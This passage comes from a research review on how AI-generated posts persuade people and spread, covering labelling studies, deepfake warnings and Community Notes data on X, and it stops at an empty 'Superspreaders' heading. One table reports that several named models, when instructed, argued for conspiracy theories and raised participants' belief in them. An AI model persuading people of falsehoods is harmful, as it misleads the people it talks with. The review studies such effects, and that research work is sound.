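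Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, examined why such conversations reduce belief. The 2,193 participants already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect did not clearly change when they halved the length of the replies, announced that the model would try to change people's minds, or presented the exchange as a debate. When they forbade the model to use facts and reasoning but still let it tell stories and appeal to empathy, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

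The second experiment is more relevant to posts, because some participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. This format kept an estimated 79% of the effect. However, the model tailored each message to the participant's own reasons for believing the theory. A post written for a whole group would presumably be less effective.

Participants also said how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to a control conversation, compared with about 13 points for participants as a whole. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether beliefs shared by friends and family are harder to change. Participants also had these conversations away from their friends. A cyclist who reads a good defence of the police on her own might accept part of it, but in the group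 she would read it above twenty comments calling it nonsense.

These results count against the strongest versions of motivated reasoning, in which evidence hardly affects people who want to believe something. But they don't imply that people would share the evidence. A message can change a believer's mind because it conflicts with what she thinks, and that conflict may be a good reason not to post it among fellow believers.

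### Messages tailored to the reader

The slopaganda argument depends on personalisation, so it matters whether tailored messages persuade better. The best-known positive result comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information about its opponent, and that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human without such information. These are almost certainly the same result in two forms, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. The comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

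Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues isolated the effect of personalisation in a much larger sample. They gave models the participants' initial opinions and reasons, and trained some models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, while even a model with the simplest instructions moved opinion by over 8 points. Telling a model to restate arguments in terms of the audience's own moral values, known as moral reframing, was less persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence.

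Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from customising messages to individual Americans. The customised messages were about as persuasive as a generic message on the same controversial issue.

The evidence therefore suggests that tailoring an argument helps a little at most. However, the persuaders in these experiments could tailor only the argument, not the conclusion. For example, a parent might get an argument about children and a shopkeeper one about theft, but both arguments would be for more police patrols. Someone who wants attention from like-minded groups can instead give each group a conclusion it already accepts. This raises *h*, the fraction of the audience who already agree, without having to persuade anyone. The small effects of personalised arguments on persuasion are not evidence that tailoring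 the conclusion would fail.

### A model that seems to favour the other party

Whether people accept an argument also depends on which side they think its author is on. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued against each person's belief in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

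Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning and the photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 22%, compared with 34% without a warning. A general warning that AI can be biased, with no mention of a party, had no clear effect. Participants who thought the model was against them wrote more and argued back more, as people defending their side would be expected to. The effect was similar whether or not their own party tends to hold the mistaken belief.

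Inside a partisan group, this would matter mainly for messages that challenge the group's views. If Republicans come to see ChatGPT as a Democratic product, they have a reason to dismiss anything it writes against their views. They have less reason to object when a fellow member posts something it wrote that supports their views, and they may not know that AI wrote it. AI authorship could then hurt conflicting posts more than confirming ones, which would make the answer to question (c) yes. Being written by a source that members see as hostile might even help a confirming post, if they enjoyed seeing that "even ChatGPT admits" they were right.

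DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test whether AI-generated content spreads faster among people who already agree with it. The model always argued against the participant's belief, and no participant was told that it favoured their own party. The study also measured persuasion in a private chat, so applying its results to sharing in a group is a guess. Labels on AI-made posts raise a related question, but they show only that an AI wrote the post, not the AI's politics.

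### Persuasion and sharing in the same experiment

A few researchers have measured both persuasion and sharing. Wack and colleagues report that DC Weekly's switch to AI did not reduce readers' willingness to share its articles and did not clearly make the articles less persuasive. In a conference poster, *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) gave AI and human authors the same prompts and compared their influence on attitudes, intended behaviour and sharing on social media. AI did better on all three, but its advantage was smaller for attitudes and intended behaviour than for sharing. This would fit the idea that people can like or share a message without changing their minds, though a poster abstract is weak evidence.

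The most detailed results come from the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, with 1,272 participants. Before and after a conversation with an AI model, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory and said how likely they would be to share it publicly. The researchers did not let anyone publish a post. The table shows the results when the researchers instructed four models to argue for the theory.

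| Model | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models raised belief considerably, but none of the increases in posting was quite statistically significant. The increases for Claude and Grok were about the same size and both narrowly missed significance, so there was probably a small real effect. Arguing against the theory had a much larger effect on posting. The share of participants who would post in favour fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against rose by 22.

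Belief and sharing were only loosely connected. When the models argued for the theory, changes in belief had a correlation of 0.41 with changes in sharing and accounted for about 17% of their variation. Arguments against the theory also improved what people said they would post, even when those people did not come to believe the theory less. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation.

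They see this as evidence against the common view that people will share inaccurate claims that suit them. But their participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so the claims didn't suit them very well. Participants also imagined posting to the general public. In a group of believers, a member would risk little damage to their reputation by posting in favour of the theory, but might risk a lot by posting against it. Marie and Petersen's finding that people share congenial stories more readily with allies is consistent with this.

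None of these three studies compared messages that confirmed participants' beliefs with ones that conflicted with them. A suitable experiment for the cycling group would give members AI-written and human-written posts on both sides of the argument about the police, then measure their opinions and which posts they shared with the group.

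## What happens when people know or suspect that content is AI-made

Most experiments on believing and sharing hid who had made each item, but people on a platform often have some idea. The picture of the police car might carry an AI label, which tells viewers that AI made or altered the content, or someone might comment that the number plate is gibberish. If recognising AI content stopped people from sharing it, such content would spread well only while it passed for human-made. But the cyclists might share a picture they know is AI-made because they agree with it, or their agreement might keep them from noticing that it is AI-made.

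### Labels, belief and persuasion

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, reported an early test of such labels, run in 2023. They showed about 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. Half of the headlines each person saw were ChatGPT's versions of the originals. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the others rated their willingness to share them. Averaged over both questions, an AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and a "false" label lowered them by 9.33, so people didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false".

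The label had this effect whether a human or an AI had written the headline. Wrongly putting an AI label on human-written headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 2.11 points and participants' willingness to share them by 3.61 points. Without labels, participants found ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the originals.

In a second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no clear effect on those told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings among those told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much among those given no explanation. Without an explanation, then, people seem to assume that AI did everything. A cyclist who used AI to move a real police car two metres into the lane might get the same reaction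 as one who invented the whole scene.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on images. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". In the second, a label saying both that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. Because all the images were misleading, the experiments can't show how labels affect harmless ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) also raises this limitation.

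AI labels seem to affect how accurate people find content more than they affect people's opinions about the issue. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), participants read a news article about universal basic income. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited effects on the other outcomes, including support for the policy.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a persuasion experiment in which GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of the 1,601 American participants read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points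 on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect.

This was a weak test of labels, because "expert AI model" is more flattering than the labels on most platforms, and 31% of the people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message anyway. The participants' political party made no clear difference to the label's effect. But Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, to leave room for persuasion, so the experiment can't show how a label affects a message that confirms a strong belief.

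Other researchers have found larger penalties by asking people to judge how persuasive an argument is. In an experiment by Teigen and colleagues, cited in the literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. These judgements don't contradict the results of Gallegos and colleagues, because people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it.

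### Labels and sharing

AI labels usually had no detectable effect on sharing intentions. When Altay and Gilardi correctly labelled every AI-written headline in their first experiment, perceived accuracy clearly fell. Willingness to share fell by 0.12 points on a six-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.34 to a rise of 0.10. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the plain AI label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, but neither drop was statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues found no clear effect on sharing intentions either.

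Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, showed health news and advertisements to 800 people in China, half of whom saw them with AI labels. On average, the labels had no clear effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. The effect on sharing differed between accurate and inaccurate items, and Li and Yang concluded that labels could slightly increase willingness to share misinformation. This evidence is weak because, although they describe the experiment as randomised, they recruited everyone who would see labels before they recruited the rest, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

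The field evidence seems to show the opposite. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared reactions to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary in the newsletter Science Says. Disclosure reduced likes by 7 to 8% and a combined measure of comments and shares by 7%. The fall in likes alone can't show whether viewers reacted differently or TikTok showed the posts to fewer people. However, Carney and colleagues also found lower engagement in eight experiments, where a platform's ranking could not have been the cause.

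These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 30% of people would share an unlabelled post, about the proportion in Stefkovics and Gere's European experiment. A relative drop of 7% would reduce that to about 28%, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues' estimates were similar, at 0.04 and 0.07. An experiment would need around 7,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop, and theirs had about 650 to 730. Their "no significant effect" and the drop on TikTok could therefore reflect the same small effect.

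| Outcome | Effect of an AI label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | small drop | Altay and Gilardi; Wittenberg and colleagues |
| Attitude to a policy | no clear effect | Gallegos and colleagues |
| Sharing intention | small drop or none, usually too small to detect | Altay and Gilardi; Wittenberg and colleagues; Gallegos and colleagues; Li and Yang |
| Likes, comments and shares on TikTok | drop of about 7% | Carney and colleagues |

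In the branching model, a 7% drop in everyone's willingness to share would barely affect a typical post with an *R* of 0.23, shrinking its average cascade from 1.30 posts to 1.27. The effect would be much larger near the threshold, where an *R* of 0.975 would fall to 0.907 and the expected cascade would shrink from 40 posts to 11. In the like-minded audience with an *R* of 1.11, the label would lower *R* to 1.03, still high enough for the picture to keep spreading. This assumes that believers react to the label as strongly as everyone else, which none of these studies tested.

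A group like the cyclists' may react differently. In Carney and colleagues' experiments, people thought creators who used AI had put in less effort, and felt less connected to them. The penalty disappeared if using the AI tool seemed to require effort. These feelings probably matter more for a travel video by a favourite creator than for a picture that a cyclist reposts to complain about the police.

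On the other hand, labels may reduce engagement more for emotional posts than for factual ones. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, describes two experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer with almost 700 participants. Labelling a post as fully AI-generated lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points if the post was meant to stir feelings and by about 27 if it was factual. For posts that AI had only enhanced, the drops were 24 and 13 points. The larger drops may not apply to the police car picture, even though it is meant to stir feelings. Emotional content in this research means things like an influencer's sunset or personal moment, where people want a real person behind the post, and anger at an opponent may not depend on that.

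People also have to notice a label before it can affect them. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted they had missed it, although they saw only one post. Many posts have no label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI content in one collection of TikTok posts was unlabelled, and 41% in a later one. Engagement did not differ significantly between labelled and unlabelled AI posts, but the two groups may have differed in topic or quality, which could have hidden an effect. The EU's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. However, LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a recent audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified had a label from the platform.

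If platforms label only some AI content, people may trust unlabelled content more. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines. But LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that creators may be less willing to disclose their use of AI if disclosure reduces engagement.

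### Warnings that people believe

A label can fail because people miss it, don't trust it, or accept that the content is fake but are still influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this last possibility with videos they had made themselves, so nobody could have seen them before. In the first two of three experiments, a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Some groups read beforehand that the video was a deepfake. Others saw a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

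| Group in the second experiment | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Control video, no audible confession | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, about 37% as much. That percentage is rough because each group had only about 35 to 50 people. Clark and Lewandowsky found that even participants who said they knew the video was fake relied on what it showed. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer appearing to confess to eating meat. Warned viewers again leaned towards believing the confession, although this experiment had no control video for comparison.

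The fictional setting may have exaggerated the effect. The participants knew only what the researchers told them about Carter, and some may have reasoned that an official who features in a story about a bribe probably took one. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out this kind of explanation. The average guilt rating for a real video of the confession was also lower when the researchers falsely described it as a deepfake (1.29) than when they gave no warning (2.18).

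Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found something similar with text in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either a neutral article or a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the one-sided article, which named either a human or ChatGPT as its author. The article influenced people's reasoning about economics in both cases, and the effect did not differ significantly between them.

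Some participants first read an explanation of why AI systems can be biased or make things up. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's brief disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no clear effect on trust or on the article's influence. In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced its influence, but only the correction combined with the explanation removed it. Spearing and colleagues note that even people who distrust AI may rely on something it wrote if it fits what they already believe.

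Neither team measured sharing. Their results are most relevant to the cyclist who learns from a label that the picture is fake and decides not to repost it. She may still think a little worse of the police.

### Spotting AI without a label

Without a label, people have to judge for themselves whether content is AI-made, and they are not very good at it. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, nine of them real and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After each video, they also said how certain they were and how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends.

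More accurate participants were only slightly more certain of their judgements, although average certainty, at 63.7%, looks well calibrated. The least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time and 62% certain, while the most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time and 67% certain. The people most likely to pass on an AI video as real therefore had little sense of how often they were wrong.

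Xue and colleagues measured excess certainty by subtracting accuracy from certainty. Participants whose excess certainty was one standard deviation higher (about 21 percentage points) were 0.33 points more willing to share on a seven-point scale. Excess certainty went with more willingness to share when participants judged a video to be human-made, but with less when they judged it to be AI-made. An AI video could therefore spread more if viewers confidently mistake it for human-made, and less if they confidently recognize it as AI-made.

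Across individual videos, however, the overall association was only 0.05 points per standard deviation. None of this shows that certainty causes sharing. People who tend to choose high numbers on every scale would produce part of the same pattern. Asking people to judge the source just before asking about sharing may also have made the source matter more than it does in a real feed. The videos showed ordinary scenes, which gave viewers little to agree or disagree with.

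In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 785 people, mostly from the United States, India and Singapore, about a wider range of material: 8,925 news items, social media posts and phishing messages, with and without pictures. People were generally less willing to believe or share a post if they thought AI had made it.

People were still willing to share some posts they believed were AI-made. The researchers selected 100 posts that people were about equally sure were AI-made, with average ratings of around 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average willingness to share was 0.65 for 50 of them and 0.05 for the other 50. In the more shareable posts, the text and picture matched better, and people found them more moving and more trustworthy. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose posts with extreme scores and only three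 to five people rated each post. Still, it suggests that suspecting AI is only one of several things that affect sharing, and often not the main one.

### When belief decides what looks fake

Clark and Lewandowsky cite earlier research in which people were less likely to spot a deepfake video if they agreed with its content. If the cyclists also find it harder to recognise AI pictures they agree with, recognition would slow the spread of AI content least in the groups where it already spreads most easily.

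Psychologists have a way to separate this kind of bias from a lack of skill. Let *H* be the proportion of AI images that a person calls AI-made and *F* the proportion of real photographs that she wrongly calls AI-made. The function *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher *d′* means a person is better at telling real content from AI-made content. A positive *c* means they tend to answer "real", and a negative *c* means they tend to answer "AI".

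Suppose a cyclist looks at pictures that embarrass the police and calls 40% of the AI images and 15% of the real photographs AI-made. For pictures that embarrass cyclists, the figures are 70% and 40%. Her *d′* is about 0.78 in both cases, so she is equally good at telling real from fake. But *c* falls from 0.64 to −0.14, because she needs much less evidence to call an unwelcome picture fake. Teaching her to look for strange hands or garbled text might raise *d′* without changing the difference in *c*. An experimenter could measure that difference by showing cyclists and police families the same pictures.

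In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the average *d′* was 0.66. The average *c* was close to zero, so people did not lean towards either answer overall. But they could still have leaned one way for welcome content and the other way for unwelcome content.

Shen and colleagues found that when participants thought a news item with a picture was AI-made, one of the main reasons they gave was that the news didn't seem true. This suggests that people's beliefs could affect whether they suspect AI. It also makes it hard to interpret the finding that people share suspected AI content less, because their disbelief may have led to the suspicion rather than resulted from it.

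Warnings might also work differently depending on whether people agree with the content. In Kreps and colleagues' experiment with stories about migrants, some readers saw a warning that the article might be misleading and AI-generated. According to Spearing and colleagues, the warning made Democrats find a story that suited their politics less credible but had no clear effect on one that didn't. Republicans showed the reverse pattern. The experiment was small, so the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. The results don't show that warnings generally have no effect on content that people agree with.

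*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines how people argued about the authenticity of a recording posted during Sudan's civil war. The news presenter Jonny Gould posted it on X in March 2024. In it, the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated. Among 106 of the most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust.

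Few of the distrustful commenters gave AI as a reason. Mohamed assigned one to three reasons to each of their comments, and only 10.3% of those reasons concerned AI. Distrust of Gould or his motives made up 37%, inconsistencies in the story 19.2% and support for the army or al-Burhan 15.1%. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording but rejected Gould's account of it, for example by arguing that soldiers had good reason to occupy the buildings. The 82.1% therefore overstates how many people thought the recording was fake.

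Mohamed concludes that political views shaped these judgements more than skill at spotting AI. That is plausible, and if so, the same audience might accept an equally crude fake about the other side. But distrusting a source is not always motivated reasoning, because a commenter who knew nothing about audio technology could sensibly doubt an explosive recording from someone she considered unreliable.

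People can also doubt real recordings. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him alive were AI-generated. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. The overall figure doesn't show whether his opponents doubted the video more than his supporters did.

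Calling something AI-generated doesn't always make people doubt it, however. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was authentic. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% accepted the claim. The most common reason commenters gave was that the recording was too complex for AI, with people talking over each other and sharing inside jokes. That argument would be less convincing now.

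The Sudanese comments come from only two posts, and choosing the most-liked comments favours opinions that were popular among people who saw those posts. Mohamed also had to infer beliefs from what people wrote in public during a war. Someone who privately found the al-Burhan recording convincing might have attacked Gould anyway, while others who immediately recognised it as AI might have scrolled past without commenting.

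## How AI-generated posts spread across whole platforms

Most of the evidence on how far AI posts spread on real platforms comes from X. Misleading AI posts there received somewhat more reposts than other misleading posts, but during one election AI images in general received far fewer views than other images. The two results come from very different samples.

### Misleading posts on X

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs compared 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. They used only posts with a Community Note, a correction written by users, that X showed to everyone. X does this only if other users with differing perspectives rate the note helpful.

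A post counted as AI-generated if Google's language model Gemma 3 classified at least one of its helpful notes as referring to AI-generated content. This gave 6,024 AI-generated posts, or 7.3% of the total.

| Measure | AI posts compared with other misleading posts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (times X displayed the post) | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

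The adjusted figures come from a negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which a few posts have enormous totals. In simplified form:

$$\log E[Y] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \text{controls}$$

*Y* is the number of reposts, likes or impressions, and AI is 1 for an AI post and 0 for any other. For reposts, β₁ was 0.148, which corresponds to 15.9% more reposts for AI posts (*e*^0.148 ≈ 1.159). The controls are the post's topic, tone, believability, harmfulness and media type, the month, and the author's followers, account age and verification status.

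Dividing reposts by impressions estimates how readily viewers shared the posts. On the raw averages, AI posts got 1.169/1.402, or 0.83 times as many reposts per impression as other posts. After adjustment, they got 1.159/1.123, or 1.03 times as many. These ratios are approximate because a few huge posts dominate the averages and the adjusted figures come from separate models. But they suggest that much of the AI advantage came from greater exposure, and that once X had displayed a post, viewers were about as likely to repost it whether or not AI had made it.

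But exposure is partly a result of sharing, because each repost brings new views. Suppose that *R* in the branching model is 0.77 for ordinary misleading posts and that viewers are 3.2% more likely to share AI ones. The AI posts would then get about 12% more views and 16% more reposts, almost exactly the adjusted figures. X's ranking could produce nearly the same totals by showing AI posts to more people who were no more likely to share them than ordinary ones, so the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

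The controls may also remove part of AI's effect on reposts. About 87% of the AI posts had a picture, video or animation, compared with 70% of the others, and posts with images got 30% more reposts than posts without media. A cyclist with no photograph of Station Road might once have complained in text alone, but can now add a generated picture. If the picture gets her more reposts, AI has helped her post spread, but comparing AI pictures with other pictures would miss this.

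AI posts were about twice as likely as the others to be about entertainment (18.7% against 9.9%) and less likely to be about politics (38.8% against 46.9%). Gemma 3 also rated more of them as low in believability (77% against 62%). Across the whole sample, posts with low believability ratings tended to get more likes and impressions than more believable ones, which would fit the idea that people often share things for reasons other than believing them. However, Gemma 3 had been told that users had flagged every post as misleading, and it rated how believable the posts would be to a general audience. A group that already holds the belief behind a claim may find the claim obvious even when it looks absurd to the general public.

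People who posted AI content were slightly more conservative than other posters. Drolsbach and colleagues estimated posters' politics from the public figures they followed, but could do so for only 27,985 posts. On a scale from −1 (Democrat) to +1 (Republican), the average was 0.27 for AI posts and 0.19 for the rest. These scores don't measure the politics of the people who saw the posts. A conservative's followers probably lean the same way, but a conservative's post, such as a fake picture of a footballer, may not confirm a conservative belief.

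The comparison therefore resembles question (b), whether AI content spreads faster than human-made content, without requiring the content to confirm what readers believe. It also doesn't measure speed.

### What Community Notes leave out

The average post in this sample had about 2 million impressions and 1,400 reposts, while the average cascade in Goel and colleagues' Twitter data had 1.3 posts. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), an early study of the same kind, found 556 posts with AI images or videos that together had over 1.5 billion views, an average of about 2.7 million. People write notes on posts they have seen and think are worth correcting, so these samples consist largely of posts that were already popular.

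This can distort the comparison if AI posts need more views than other posts before they get a note. Suppose views follow a power law, a common approximation for online popularity in which the average views of posts above any threshold are proportional to that threshold. If a misleading photograph needs 100,000 views to attract a note and an AI picture needs 112,000, the AI pictures with notes will average 12% more views even if the two kinds are equally popular overall.

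Some evidence suggests that AI posts take longer to attract note writers' attention. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that the median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos, which pair real footage with a misleading description. The delay may give AI posts more time to spread uncorrected. In X's early tests, people who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost it. A later analysis found no clear drop in overall engagement, probably because most notes arrived too late.

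The requirement for agreement matters more for like-minded groups. If drivers rate a note on the police car picture as helpful and cyclists rate it as unhelpful, X may never show the note, and the picture stays out of Drolsbach and colleagues' sample. Posts whose supporters defend them are therefore among the most likely to be missing, even though they would best show how content that confirms people's beliefs spreads.

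Chrysidis and colleagues avoided this problem by including notes that had not been rated helpful. They collected notes up to January 2026 on 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries, then used keywords and Gemma 3 to sort them into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated content. Within each month, they called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1%. Their measure of virality is:

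$$V = \frac{P(\text{category} \mid \text{viral})}{P(\text{category})}$$

AI images had an average *V* of about 1.56. *V* would have that value in a month when AI images made up 16% of all image posts and 25% of the viral ones.

| Type of misleading post | *V* for images | *V* for videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

AI posts were over-represented among viral posts in most months. The monthly figures vary widely because only about 20 image posts and 30 video posts went viral each month. *V* also does not adjust for topic or for the size of the author's following.

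"Viral" here mainly means well liked. Posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample had about seven likes for every repost, so likes dominate any sum of the two. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts got fewer reposts and replies per like than miscaptioned posts did. Similarly, in Drolsbach and colleagues' raw figures, AI posts got 48% more likes but only 17% more reposts. A like does not pass a post on to anyone, although it may lead X's ranking to show the post to more people.

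This is also the best evidence so far on AI video. The number of notes on AI videos rose sharply after the releases of OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, but AI videos had a smaller advantage over other misleading posts than AI images did.

### AI images in elections

Results differ when researchers study all the images in a discussion, including those nobody corrected. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the vote. They trained a detector to find AI-generated images, all of which they call deepfakes, even cartoons. The detector flagged 5.9% of images overall and 7.9% on X.

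In a test on images from the same platforms, the detector caught 77.9% of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. Both kinds of error can be taken into account:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{0.059 - 0.008}{0.779 - 0.008} \approx 6.6\%$$

The correction is small overall but matters where AI images are rare. On Bluesky, the detector flagged only 2.2% of images, and over a third of those would be false alarms. Livernoche and colleagues also say many of the flagged non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays.

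On X, posts with AI images got fewer views than other posts, whether their authors leaned left, leaned right or had unclear politics. The results for likes and reposts were similar. AI images made up 7.9% of image posts but received 0.5% of the views. If both figures cover the same posts, the average AI image got about a seventeenth of the views of the average other image. Images that attacked a politician or a group did especially badly. Realistic fabrications, which could pass for news pictures, did better than most other political AI images.

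Part of the gap is probably due to who posted the images. The accounts that posted the most AI images mostly had small followings, while the other images would include those from parties and news outlets. Livernoche and colleagues did not adjust for follower counts, so their figures can't show whether the same account would have got more views with a photograph.

They also report that AI images made up 9.2% of the images posted by right-leaning users and 3.9% of those posted by left-leaning users. Much of this difference arises because most of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where people of all political leanings posted few AI images. On X, the figures were 9.7% for right-leaning users and 6.5% for left-leaning users, and on Bluesky they were 1.7% and 2.0%.

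The most popular AI images can get more views than the most popular photographs even if the average AI image gets fewer views than the average photograph. Suppose that people post 10,000 AI images and 10,000 photographs. Ten of the AI images become hits, with an average of 1.4 million views, and 100 of the photographs do, with an average of 1 million. All the rest get 100 views each. A researcher who looks only at hits will find that AI images get 40% more views, even though across all the posts the average AI image gets about 1,500 views and the average photograph about 10,100.

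The comparison groups also differ between samples. In the Community Notes samples, AI images are compared with other misleading posts, often miscaptioned photographs. In the Canadian sample, they are compared with other images about the election, including accurate news. Both results could be right if AI makes false claims slightly more shareable but most AI images are jokes and decorations that few people care about.

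*The Meme Is the Message*, by Chang, Shaman and colleagues, analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US presidential election and found that meme format predicted engagement better than AI generation did. An earlier version, *Generative Memesis* (2024), suggested that synthetic content may not increase engagement on its own. But AI images in meme format got more engagement than the separate effects of AI and meme format would predict.

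This is the same kind of comparison as in question (c), but it looks at meme format instead of fit with readers' beliefs. Memes often depend on jokes that a group already shares, so the result could reflect fit with an audience. AI could equally be good at making absurd pictures that people of all opinions enjoy. The researchers didn't measure the beliefs of the people who liked the memes.

Livernoche and colleagues suggest that the main danger is a few believable fabrications, perhaps circulating within tightly connected communities, rather than a large volume of AI images. Realistic fabrications did perform better, which gives this some support. But the study counted views across all of X and did not examine individual communities, so the claim about communities remains a guess.

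### Superspreaders

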